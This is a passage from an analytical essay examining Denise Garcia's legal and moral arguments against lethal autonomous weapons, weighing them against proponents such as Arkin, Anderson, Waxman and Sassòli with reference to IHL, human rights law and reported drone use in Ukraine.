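# Denise Garcia's legal and moral case against autonomous weapons

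## Garcia's argument and the law it rests on

Denise Garcia, a professor of political science and international affairs at Northeastern University in Boston, argues that states should agree by treaty never to let a machine decide to kill a human being. Her university profile lists a Geneva doctorate in international relations and international law, and several posts connected to diplomacy on these weapons. She is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a nongovernmental organisation that wants them prohibited. From 2017 to 2022 she sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an independent scientific group. The German Foreign Office funded the panel, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). She then joined the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government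 launched the commission in 2023, and it finished its work in September 2025, according to HCSS, the research centre in The Hague that ran its secretariat.

Garcia's early books dealt with small arms and disarmament diplomacy. Her main texts on autonomous weapons begin with "The Case against Killer Robots", published in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2014, which she reworked as *Welcome to the World of Killer Robots* in *Global Challenges* in 2019. She makes the moral argument most plainly in *Killer Robots*, a short essay in *Ethics & International Affairs* from April 2015, and the legal argument in a long article, *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (2016). Her book *The AI Military Race* (Oxford University Press, 2023) combines both arguments with an account of a decade of UN talks. She is both a scholar of the dispute and a party to it, and followed the talks as an "insider participant-observer",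 according to Northeastern University's summary.

### What counts as an autonomous weapons system

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Garcia defined it in almost the same words in 2015. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes how such a weapon works. Before launch, people give it a target profile, a set of technical indicators that its sensors can detect. During operation, its software compares the sensor data with the profile, and the weapon applies force when the two match. An operator may be watching and may be able to override the weapon, but it needs no human input to attack. People choose the general type of target in advance, but the match between sensor data and profile determines which particular target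 is attacked and when.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because, as Garcia points out in the 2016 article, a human operator must control it constantly in real time. She quotes at length a July 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers make the same distinction. They classify an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people meeting preset criteria as autonomous, but exclude cruise missiles and piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions.

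Software that only advises a commander is harder to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. Such decision-support systems sift intelligence, flag possible targets or recommend a course of action, and a person then decides. Blanchard and Bruun compare what happens when each kind of system mistakes a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapons system will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas decision-support software leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Some machines can leave the decision to a person or act by themselves. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target by itself. Garcia's own example, from 2019, is the sentry robot that South Korea keeps in the demilitarised zone. Humans operate it, but it also has an automatic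 setting in which it detects body heat and fires a machine gun.

On the definition above, some lethal autonomous weapons arguably existed in 2015, when Garcia claimed that they "do not yet exist". Blanchard and Bruun note that even landmines sometimes count as autonomous weapons. In 2019 Garcia still listed the Israeli Harop drone among the "forerunners" of killer robots, although she described it as able to select targets on its own after hours of loitering, which fits her definition of a killer robot. She seems to have had in mind machines that hunt people in open and changing surroundings. Such machines have now killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that in 2024 a swarm of ten drones, with AI identifying the targets, killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, probably the first such deaths. He adds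 that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Garcia framed her 2016 proposal as prevention, but a treaty signed today would come after the weapons were first used, though it might still come before they are widely used.

Garcia objects to "the delegation of decisions to target and to kill" to an algorithm, a phrase from her 2023 book that Allison Pytlak quotes in her *Book Review* for *Global Policy*. She does not oppose all military AI, and in 2015 she welcomed robots for reconnaissance, demining and disaster work. She had taken the same position as the book in 2016, when she wrote that earlier treaties mostly outlawed particular weapons for their harmful effects, whereas a ban here must prohibit handing over the authority to kill. On that view, the Korean sentry robot becomes unacceptable only when someone switches it to automatic and a soldier no longer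 decides whether to fire. She was less careful in December 2023, when she told Northeastern Global News, in *Military AI*, that "AI should not be trusted to make decisions about warfare." Taken literally, that covers much more than the choice of whom to kill, but her legal argument supports only the objection to delegating that choice.

### The laws of war and human rights law

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the laws of war, applies only in armed conflict. It limits how the parties fight, whether or not their cause is just. Its main texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. Many of the rules are also customary law, so they bind even states that never signed the treaties. The argument about autonomous weapons is mostly about three of the duties IHL imposes.

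Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out the central text, Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids both targeting civilians and attacking indiscriminately. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a method or means that cannot be so directed, or uses one whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The first test concerns the attacker's conduct, but the other two concern the weapon or method, so an attack with a weapon that fails either of them is indiscriminate however careful the commander is. The same weapon may pass in one place and fail in another. In her 2019 article, Garcia concedes that automatic recognition can pick out a tank in an uncluttered desert, but denies that vision systems can tell a combatant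 from a child.

Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Garcia's example is a legitimate target next to a school with children in it. There is no common unit for weighing the children against the target, so someone has to judge in advance, on incomplete information. At one point in the 2016 article, she instead describes proportionality as a rule against using more force than a military result requires, which is closer to the separate idea of military necessity. The treaty test is stricter, since it can forbid an attack even if it uses the least force that would achieve the result. Her argument depends on the treaty test, because a computer might well calculate the least force needed better than a person.

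Precaution is the duty to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The duty continues after launch, when it is unclear who can still notice a mistake by an autonomous weapons system. Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to review new weapons for legality before using them, but Garcia observes that only a handful do so regularly.

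Human rights law protects individuals from abuse by states, in peace and in war. Its most relevant provision here is the right to life, in Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Governments may suspend some of the Covenant's rights in an emergency, but not this one. Human rights law limits killing much more strictly than the law of war does. A soldier in battle may shoot an enemy soldier simply because he is one, even if he is threatening nobody at that moment. A police officer may kill only as a last resort, to stop a grave and immediate threat to life, and a suspect is otherwise entitled to the presumption of innocence and a trial.

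Human rights law and international humanitarian law (IHL) both apply in wartime. Garcia cites the International Court of Justice, which confirmed this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. But the court also said that in hostilities, IHL determines whether a killing is "arbitrary" and so breaches the right to life, which weakens her position somewhat. On that reading, a battlefield killing that satisfied IHL would ordinarily satisfy the right to life as well. Human rights law supports her case more strongly away from the battlefield.

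### Five branches of law

Garcia's 2016 article examines drones, autonomous weapons and cyber attacks together under five branches of international law. Two are international humanitarian law (IHL) and human rights law. A third is the law on the use of force, which governs whether a state may resort to force. She recognises only two lawful grounds for doing so, self-defence and authorisation by the UN Security Council, and she fears that states able to fight without risking their own soldiers will go to war more readily. The fourth, the law of state responsibility, determines when a wrongful act counts as the act of a state and what reparation that state owes.

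She calls the fifth branch the "law of the commons", her own label for the rules on areas that no state may claim, such as the high seas, Antarctica and outer space. States must manage these areas cooperatively and, in her account, keep them free of militarisation. She applies this branch almost entirely to cyberspace, which she wants states to treat as a commons. It adds little to the case against autonomous weapons, and she names only the other four branches in her 2019 article on killer robots and drones.

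Garcia goes beyond IHL because it applies only in armed conflict, and she expects autonomous weapons to be used elsewhere too. Police in several countries already used robots when she wrote, and she predicted that most future arms would be used in peacetime, above all in law enforcement. In 2019 she added that governments might use them against their own citizens. Her prediction about frequency remains unproven, and the killings that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes took place in a war. But her legal point does not depend on that prediction. If police use a machine that kills on its own decision where there is no armed conflict, showing that it obeys the laws of war does not show that its use is lawful.

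### The case in five premises

Put in order, the argument that runs through these texts is this:

1. No one can rely on machines to follow IHL.
2. Even if machines could follow it, killing by machine would breach other law and human dignity.
3. Responsibility for unlawful killings would dissolve.
4. Humans must therefore keep control of the decision to kill.
5. Only a new treaty can secure that control.

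Garcia uses the first premise to argue against what she calls "ethical autonomy", the proposal to program weapons to follow law and ethics by themselves. She states the premise more firmly in some places than in others. In 2015 she wrote that nobody had demonstrated ethical autonomy and that no evidence showed "every machine" would comply fully, a standard that no army could meet for every soldier. In 2016 she called proportionality "probably unworkable" for such systems. In 2019 she wrote that killer robots "will be unable" to evaluate proportionality satisfactorily, but a few lines later she allowed that engineers might one day build robots that can.

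She can make that concession because her second premise is meant to hold even if the first fails. In 2015 she said that programmers might manage to write the law into the weapons, but that "even that will not be good enough", since moral discernment is a human trait. The 2016 article turns this into a legal claim, that weapons that one day comply with IHL will still violate other rules of international law. It gives three reasons for alarm: wars will be easier to start, hard ethical decisions will give way to technical shortcuts, and humans will for the first time be absent from the final decision to kill. None of these is itself a rule of law, so her legal claim rests on the right to life, which she treats as a peremptory norm, one from which no state may depart, and on the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no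 specific rule exists.

In her 2019 article, Garcia goes further, writing that a robot capable of complex decisions about whom to kill is at least as threatening as one that cannot tell civilians from combatants. Progress in the technology therefore becomes another reason to ban it. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make a similar argument in *Programmed to Obey*, opposing autonomous weapons even where the machines follow the rules better than humans do.

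The third premise concerns the accountability gap, a situation in which an unlawful killing occurs and no one can properly be held responsible. In 2016, Garcia considered the hardware manufacturer, the programmers, the commander, and the subordinate who launched the weapon, and doubted that responsibility would fall on any of them. This premise partly depends on the first, because if a machine never broke the law, there would be no unlawful killing for anyone to answer for. The gap therefore matters in proportion to how often machines break the law.

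The fourth premise requires different amounts of human control, for different lengths of time, depending on which earlier premise supports it. Humans need to stay in charge only until machines improve if the sole problem is that machines break the rules, but permanently if killing by machine is wrong in itself. Garcia means permanent control. She wrote in 2015 that life-and-death decisions "should stay firmly within the human purview", and in 2019 she listed the tasks involved as overseeing targets, authorising attacks and overriding them as an operation evolves.

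The last step is a political judgement as much as a legal one, because a government could accept all the earlier steps and still prefer national rules. Garcia begins the 2016 article by allowing that existing law "may suffice" for the new technologies. She concludes that it does not suffice for autonomous systems, and that a treaty banning them in advance is the "surest path", though she does not call it the only one. In 2025 she helped draft GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, whose five core recommendations ask for a legally binding commitment only on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Eighteen people, including the chair, had to agree on that text, so it is poor evidence that she has changed her mind about the treaty. It does suggest that the fifth premise is hard to get agreement on, even in a commission that accepts much of the fourth.

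## Whether machines can obey the laws of war

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that human soldiers sometimes behave badly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this argument in his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq, reported by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. About one in ten admitted mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Only about 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war in combat, even after training.

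Several causes of these failures would not affect a machine. It feels no anger or fear, and it does not need to shoot first to save itself, so it can hold fire while a target is in doubt. Its sensors may eventually see through walls, and it can combine data from many sources faster than a person. Arkin also thinks it could avoid fitting new information to what it already expects, as people do under stress. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, it seems partly because its crew made this mistake.

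### Checking each attack against coded rules

Arkin's laboratory designed software to check every attack before the weapon fired. This "governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. The weapon's sensors first classify a possible target and estimate how certain the classification is. If the certainty is high enough, the governor compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if it breaches any of them. The governor then checks whether the orders require an attack on this kind of target, and holds fire if they do not. Last, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least surrounding damage, and blocks the attack if even that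 damage is too great for a target of that importance.

In one simulated test, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, and the software chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin called the work "baby-steps". The design also assumed that sensors would one day tell combatants from civilians accurately, and Garcia doubts this assumption most.

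### The cost of forgoing better weapons

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, think lawful autonomous weapons could come sooner if their tasks are more limited. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they point out that a weapon whose software selects the target is indiscriminate only if no one can supply it with information reliable enough to aim it at a lawful one. A system that attacks submarines or incoming missiles meets few civilians, if any. In more crowded places, a cautious state could program a fixed rule, such as not firing if the weapon detects any person within a set distance of the target. The rule would stop many attacks that the law allows, but the machine would not have to weigh lives against military advantage.

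They also argue that a ban would harm civilians in a less visible way. If automation could make attacks more precise, a treaty that stopped its development would leave civilians exposed to less precise ones. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, a shorter version of the argument in The New Republic, they write that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains". On this view, soldiers' compassion and self-control matter because they protect civilians, so if a machine protected civilians more reliably, its lack of these virtues would not matter. Arkin goes a little further and suggests that there might be a moral imperative to use machines that had proved better than soldiers.

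Marco Sassòli (2014), a professor of international law in Geneva, reached a similar position in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* from his experience of wars. He had seen many violations by people and none by robots, although he admits that no robots were present. He thinks it more reasonable to expect an engineer in a peaceful workplace to obey the law than a soldier under fire. His hope depends on whether the machine can perceive the legally relevant facts, can apply the law to them, and never does anything its makers did not want. Heller (2023) treats machine compliance as only a matter of time, and complains that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly.

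One weakness in this case is that some of the advantages come from removing the soldier from the battlefield, which does not require autonomy. A drone operator thousands of miles away is also out of danger and can wait until the target is clear. An autonomous drone should therefore often be compared with a remotely piloted one, and the survey of frightened and angry troops in Iraq is poor evidence about how drone operators behave. Arkin himself also lists atrocities that do not come from lost tempers, such as killings meant to punish a population or further a strategy. A machine that feels no hatred will still carry out orders for such killings efficiently, unless its software contains a prohibition that its owners cannot switch off.

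### Garcia's technical objections

Garcia took the term "ethical autonomy" from this literature, where it had appeared in the title of Arkin's 2010 article. In her April 2015 essay for *Ethics & International Affairs*, she sets out the supporters' case fairly, including the claim that there would be fewer atrocities driven by rage or revenge, and grants that the arguments seem convincing. She objects that nobody has demonstrated ethical autonomy, calls autonomous systems "inherently unpredictable", and sees no guarantee against malfunction, such as a coding error. She adds that less scrupulous users will get the weapons even if careful states program them well.

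The charge of unpredictability applies less to such a weapon's written rules than to its sensors and recognition software. A rule against bombing a hospital gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, but the sensors and software must turn a shadow or a heat signature into a fact such as "hospital" or "combatant", and they do this much less dependably. Garcia says that robots will be unable to recognise cultural treasures, signals of neutrality or the sanctity of places. Arkin's simulation suggests that a robot can at least avoid bombing a cemetery marked on a map. A makeshift clinic or a white flag is harder to recognise because it appears on no map. In 2013, Arkin still considered it an unsolved problem to recognise people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered.

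Garcia's objection is strongest on proportionality. In her 2016 article, she writes that it must be weighed in "dynamic environments that require highly qualitative and subjective knowledge". Sassòli denies that targeting calls for subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. Arkin's prototype shows how both could be partly right. It looked up whether an attack was permitted in a table with five grades of military importance and four of collateral damage. The researchers had made the value judgements in advance when they filled in the table, using invented values.

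That works as long as the battle resembles what the programmers imagined, but the military value of a target changes. A bridge may be vital in the morning and nearly worthless by evening if the troops who needed it have already crossed. Sassòli accepts that the weapon would need constant updates on military advantage, which require a communications link. Anderson and Waxman note that an enemy can jam or hack the link, and that one response is to cut it and let the weapon run on its own programming. In Ukraine, resistance to jamming is one of the main attractions of autonomy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. So the weapons with most reason to be autonomous will often be those that cannot receive the updates. This is a serious problem for a drone that searches for hours, though a negligible one for an interceptor that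 flies for a few seconds.

The 2016 article also cites faulty sensors and the unpredictable results when algorithms from different countries meet in battle. Garcia mentions compassion too, though she concedes that acting without passion can be useful. Compassion is not really a point about obeying the law, since a merciful soldier may spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill.

### The child with the toy gun

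Garcia's best-known illustration, from the 2015 essay, is that a system might mistake a small child pointing a toy for a kneeling soldier pointing a gun. The two are about the same height and each holds a long object level with the ground, so the child would match a target profile made up of such features. A person would use other clues, such as the size of the head, the way the child moves, or the other children nearby.

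She attributes this to "some defect", but it could also happen when the camera and code work exactly as the designers intended, if the profile is too crude for the scene. Engineers can correct a coding error once they find it, but every recognition system that works from uncertain images will misclassify some people, and its designers can only make such errors rarer. Horowitz (2016) wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from one holding a stick still seemed to be "on the horizon".

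Garcia's opponents can also use this example. A soldier who suddenly sees a gun pointed at him has perhaps a second to decide, and may shoot the child out of fear. Sassòli says a machine can wait and look again until someone or something has established that the target is legitimate. Whether it does depends on how its owners set it. If the profile is wrong, every weapon with the same software will make the same mistake about every child in that pose, while soldiers' mistakes vary from one person to the next.

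### A calculation with invented numbers

Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that 1,000 people are in a town and 20 of them are combatants. A machine correctly flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. For a soldier, the rates are 80% and 5%.

| | Combatants flagged (of 20) | Civilians flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
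| Machine | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| Soldier | 16 | 49 | 25% |

A supporter of the machine will say that it finds three more combatants than the soldier and endangers 29 fewer civilians, so anyone who insists on using the soldier must explain that choice to those 29. Garcia can answer that half the people the machine flags are civilians, even though its false alarm rate is only 2%, because the town has 49 civilians for every combatant. For nine in ten flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 0.2%. If half the people in the town were combatants, the same machine would flag 475 of them and only 10 civilians. A test result from one battlefield is therefore weak evidence of how the machine will perform on another.

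Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt, and this applies to each person separately. Someone the machine has flagged is about as likely to be a civilian as a combatant, so their status is in doubt, and someone the soldier has flagged is probably a civilian. Neither may fire on the flag alone. Comparing the two rows therefore does not settle the legal question, because a lower average error does not excuse shooting a particular person whose status is unclear. Similarly, a court may not convict a suspect whose guilt is in doubt, even if it convicts fewer innocent people than another court.

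The presumption does not require certainty or set a percentage. Anderson and Waxman call the required level of confidence an important open question, for people as well as machines. A state could set the threshold very high and accept that the weapon would hold fire on many combatants. Arkin hopes for better compliance with the law without any loss of military performance. These goals may conflict, because a commander who wants more targets can get them by lowering the threshold.

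### Guarantees and evidence

If Garcia is demanding certainty that machines will obey the laws of war, her objection fails, because soldiers can't guarantee that either. Arkin expects machines to behave better than people, but not perfectly. If a state needed a guarantee against error before using a weapon, no state could lawfully send an infantryman into a town.

Garcia's argument is more persuasive as a demand for evidence. Her own organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), presented it that way at the UN in May 2025, in its *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, delivered by Peter Asaro. ICRAC says that the tools to verify such AI systems do not yet exist. It says that good training data is scarce in a war zone, and that testing has to start again after each substantial software update because the update may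 damage something that worked before. The committee also warns that a weapon may hit exactly what its software aims at and still fail to meet the legal requirements of distinction and proportionality. Its evidence from current wars is less direct, because it comes mainly from decision-support software that lists targets for people to approve.

The proponents lack figures too. The Iraq survey recorded attitudes and admitted mistreatment, but not how often troops mistook civilians for fighters, so it provides no error rate to compare with a machine's. Sassòli says states must first agree on how to compare machines with soldiers. Arkin's position is closer to Garcia's than the dispute suggests. In 2013, he judged that machines could ultimately outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", supported a moratorium until they met international standards, and said he was not averse to an outright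 ban. He would allow the weapons once they met those standards, while Garcia holds that even complying with the law would not be enough to justify them.

### Why legal reviews do not satisfy her

International humanitarian law (IHL) already requires parties to Additional Protocol I to review new weapons. Under Article 36, they must determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Anderson and Waxman want governments to build on these reviews, give special scrutiny to weapons that select their own targets, and share their methods. They cite American practice as proof that reviews can matter. Although the United States is not a party to the Protocol, Defense Department lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber weapons later.

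Garcia doubts that states will examine themselves honestly. She notes that few conduct regular reviews, and in 2016 she said the secrecy around the American drone programme gave her little confidence that states would observe IHL once weapons became fully automatic. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had described the same limitation in a report excerpted in a casebook by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The report calls the review a process of "internal introspection, not external inspection". The review depends on good faith, and states need not disclose the results.

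Heyns recommended more openness, which could meet part of this objection, but two other problems would remain. First, the duty covers weapons of war, so a machine that a police force buys for use at home may never be reviewed. Garcia overstates this slightly when she says that the framework applies only in armed conflict, since reviewers must also consider any other rule of international law that binds the state. The second problem follows from the committee's point about updates, although Garcia did not raise it in 2016. Unlike a rifle, the recognition software in a drone may change within weeks of its review, and a lawyer who approved the old version has not examined the new one.

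### Evidence from Ukraine

When Garcia wrote in 2015 that nobody had demonstrated ethical autonomy, there was hardly any field experience to examine. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russia and Ukraine had been focusing on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes significant progress in partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical in decisions to attack.

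By 2026, such targeting was routine. Janes (2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and attack a target by itself, but the figure does not show how often software chose the target and how often an operator chose it and software only steered the final approach. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports an official claim that the software reduces misidentification by using shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys. Russian crews have responded by painting zebra stripes on their vehicles to confuse the software.

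These accounts are evidence that machines can find military equipment and that an enemy can interfere with their recognition, but they are not evidence about how well machines recognise civilians. A drone that ignores a decoy saves its owner a munition, and one that fails to recognise a striped truck usually just misses a target. The toy-gun problem is about people, who are less uniform than military equipment, and none of these accounts reports how often the software mistakes civilians for combatants.

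Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that a small Russian drone was trying to reach a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 when it crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. If they are right, the software selected a target and the drone then failed to hit it. The strike supports Garcia's warning that things go wrong, but it cannot show whether a human pilot would have chosen a better target or avoided the crash.

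Her 2015 claim therefore still holds in its narrow form. Ukraine has demonstrated autonomous targeting on a large scale, but nobody has demonstrated a weapon that reliably obeys the law. Her remark that the case for such weapons comes down to speculation about future technology is now dated, since the technology is in use and researchers could measure how it performs. The evidence will be difficult to collect, however, and Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video from which to check an attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered an Nvidia computing module with its object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable. Such code can show what the designers programmed the drone to look for, but without a camera recording it cannot establish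 what was in front of the drone when it attacked.

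## The right to life, human dignity and accountability

Garcia's most distinctive claim is that complying with international humanitarian law (IHL) would not make autonomous weapons lawful. She wrote in 2016 that even if they one day abide by IHL, "they will disrespect other rules of international law". She seems to base this argument on armed drones. She finds nothing inherently illegal in drones and accepts that their operators may be fully able to comply with IHL. But a state that uses one to kill a suspect in a country where there is no war may still breach human rights law and the law on the use of force.

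The drone example shows that a state can obey IHL and still act unlawfully. But the breach lies in where and why the state used the drone, so the example does not show that a weapon can be unlawful everywhere. Garcia makes that broader claim about autonomous weapons, so she needs a rule that killing by machine would always violate. She looks for one in the right to life and the Martens Clause, and adds that nobody would be held accountable for unlawful killings.

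### The right to life in war

Garcia calls the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights "peremptory or non-derogable", as if the two terms meant the same thing. Article 4(2) makes the right non-derogable, meaning only that governments may not suspend it. A peremptory norm is stronger, since states cannot override it even by another treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that interprets the Covenant, supports her in *General comment No. 36* (2019), which describes the obligations in Article 6 as both peremptory and non-derogable.

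States may never kill arbitrarily, but the committee also says that the right to life is not absolute. Garcia's argument therefore depends on what "arbitrary" means in battle.

The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons counts against Garcia on this question. In paragraph 25, the court said that IHL determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary, and that the answer is "not deduced from the terms of the Covenant itself". Garcia cites this paragraph, but only to show that human rights law applies in war. Under the rest of the paragraph, a machine that obeys IHL in battle does not breach Article 6 of the Covenant.

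She could answer that the law has developed since then. The court has taken a more nuanced approach in later cases, and the committee calls the two bodies of law complementary. It says that lethal force consistent with IHL and other applicable international law is "in general, not arbitrary", which allows for exceptions, though it names none. The committee also counts "lack of predictability" as an element of arbitrariness, but this probably refers to whether people can foresee how the authorities will apply the law, not to whether a machine behaves predictably.

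The committee makes a weaker claim about autonomous weapons than Garcia does. It says that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, and that states should not develop and operate them, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but it also implies that a state might meet that burden, whereas Garcia had written that the weapons will break the law. The committee's comments carry authority but do not bind states as a treaty does.

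Garcia's case may get more support from another passage, in which the committee says that states at war should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify targets, and must investigate suspected violations. A government that cannot explain why its software selected someone will struggle to do either, even if the person killed was a combatant. So a state could breach human rights standards even if its weapons hit only lawful targets. But the breach would result from opaque software and poor records, and the state could correct both without giving up autonomous weapons.

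Campaigners for a treaty accept the court's basic point. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic equate arbitrary killing in war with killing that IHL forbids, then argue that machines would struggle to follow IHL. Ali and Ramamurthy reason the same way in *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2025). This argument may be sound, but it gives no grounds for objecting to a machine that complies with IHL.

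### Policing

Outside armed conflict, the court's objection does not apply, and police may kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat. The UN Human Rights Committee says, for instance, that police may not shoot an escaping convict who poses no such threat.

This test depends on what a particular person is doing at that moment, whereas a target profile describes a type of target in advance. Police have no equivalent of the enemy combatant, whom a soldier may kill on sight. A police weapon that attacked anyone who fitted a description would therefore breach the right to life even if it always recognised them correctly. Garcia's claim holds for policing. It also holds for the targeted killings she expects states to carry out abroad with these weapons, if those killings take place outside armed conflict.

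A more advanced machine might detect imminent threats instead of types of people. Human Rights Watch points out that police must also try less extreme means before they shoot, often by talking someone down. A frightened person may not know how to behave in front of a machine, and the machine may misclassify fear as aggression. These are good reasons for doubt, but they are again predictions about technology. Because a robot has no life to protect, it could also wait longer than an officer before firing. In a narrow case, such as a gunman who is already shooting hostages, a machine's decision to fire could pass the test.

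In a 2020 comment on peaceful assembly, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the committee said that fully autonomous lethal weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly", with no exception for machines that perform well.

### Moral discernment and "immoral codes"

Garcia argues in Ethics & International Affairs that nobody can program moral discernment into a weapon, and she means this to apply on the battlefield as well. The law permits a soldier to kill an enemy but rarely obliges him to, so he can recognise a lawful target and still hold fire. Ali and Ramamurthy believe, for example, that a soldier would spare an enemy who is asleep or taking a shower. Not every soldier would, but a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have no basis for sparing him.

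In 2015 Garcia mentioned dignity only in passing, alongside accountability and justice. Human Rights Watch develops the idea much further, arguing that dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made, so the objection would remain even if the machine never hit the wrong person. In its view, whoever decides must understand the value of the life at stake, and a machine cannot. A related argument draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who think that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill a human abandons the concept of human dignity.

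In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in Military Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Global Society*, Garcia (2024) moved closer to this view. She describes a growing dehumanisation in which military technology reduces people to data and patterns, and she calls software instructions to target and kill humans "immoral codes". She also argues that such code makes unpredictable and unintended violence more likely. Making the code reliable would weaken this practical objection but not the moral one.

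She also argues that states designed the mechanisms of IHL for "hardware" and that these cannot cope with "software". This is fair to treaties that ban a particular mine or laser, since an inspector can examine the object, whereas an army can load new code onto an ordinary drone. It is less fair to the general rules of distinction and proportionality, which govern how people conduct an attack, whatever equipment they use. Garcia had made much the same point in 2016, when she wrote that a weapon's effects generally matter more under IHL than its nature.

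Militaries can also reduce people to data without using autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch describes decision-support tools that use mobile phone data to locate people and use the characteristics of known individuals to look for other targets. An officer who approves a list of such targets may know nothing about the people on it. If it is wrong to treat people as data, it is still wrong when an officer approves the list.

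### The Martens Clause

Garcia uses the Martens Clause, which appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, to turn a moral objection into a legal one. The clause first appeared in the Hague Conventions at the end of the nineteenth century. Garcia infers from it that states must assess the moral consequences of new technologies, and that a weapon might breach the clause without breaking any other rule. At one point in the 2016 article, she also equates the clause with the ban on unnecessary suffering. That ban is a separate rule about a weapon's effects on the body, and it would not support her case against a machine that fires ordinary bullets.

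Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides the reading of other rules. Garcia cites the International Court of Justice's nuclear weapons opinion for the stronger view. The judges affirmed that the clause still applies but did not conclude that it made nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Headnotes to the ICJ (1996) opinion identify the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict as the most directly relevant law. Since the appeal to public conscience did not settle whether nuclear weapons are lawful, it is unlikely to settle the question for an accurate drone.

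The two halves of the clause also need different evidence. An appeal to public conscience relies on what people feel or say about these weapons. In 2019 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant" and said international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, replies that such statements may rest on a "Yuck factor", an unreliable guide to ethics because people can feel disgust at harmless things and none at serious wrongs. He adds that even real repugnance would not prove that the law should ban something. An appeal to the principles of humanity avoids this difficulty, but it has to explain why the killing is inhumane, which brings the argument back to dignity.

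Garcia also calls the clause a "preliminary basis" for new rules, a more modest use that is easier to defend. The clause gives states a good reason to write a rule where none exists, but it is much weaker as proof that they have already broken one.

### Is a bomb more respectful?

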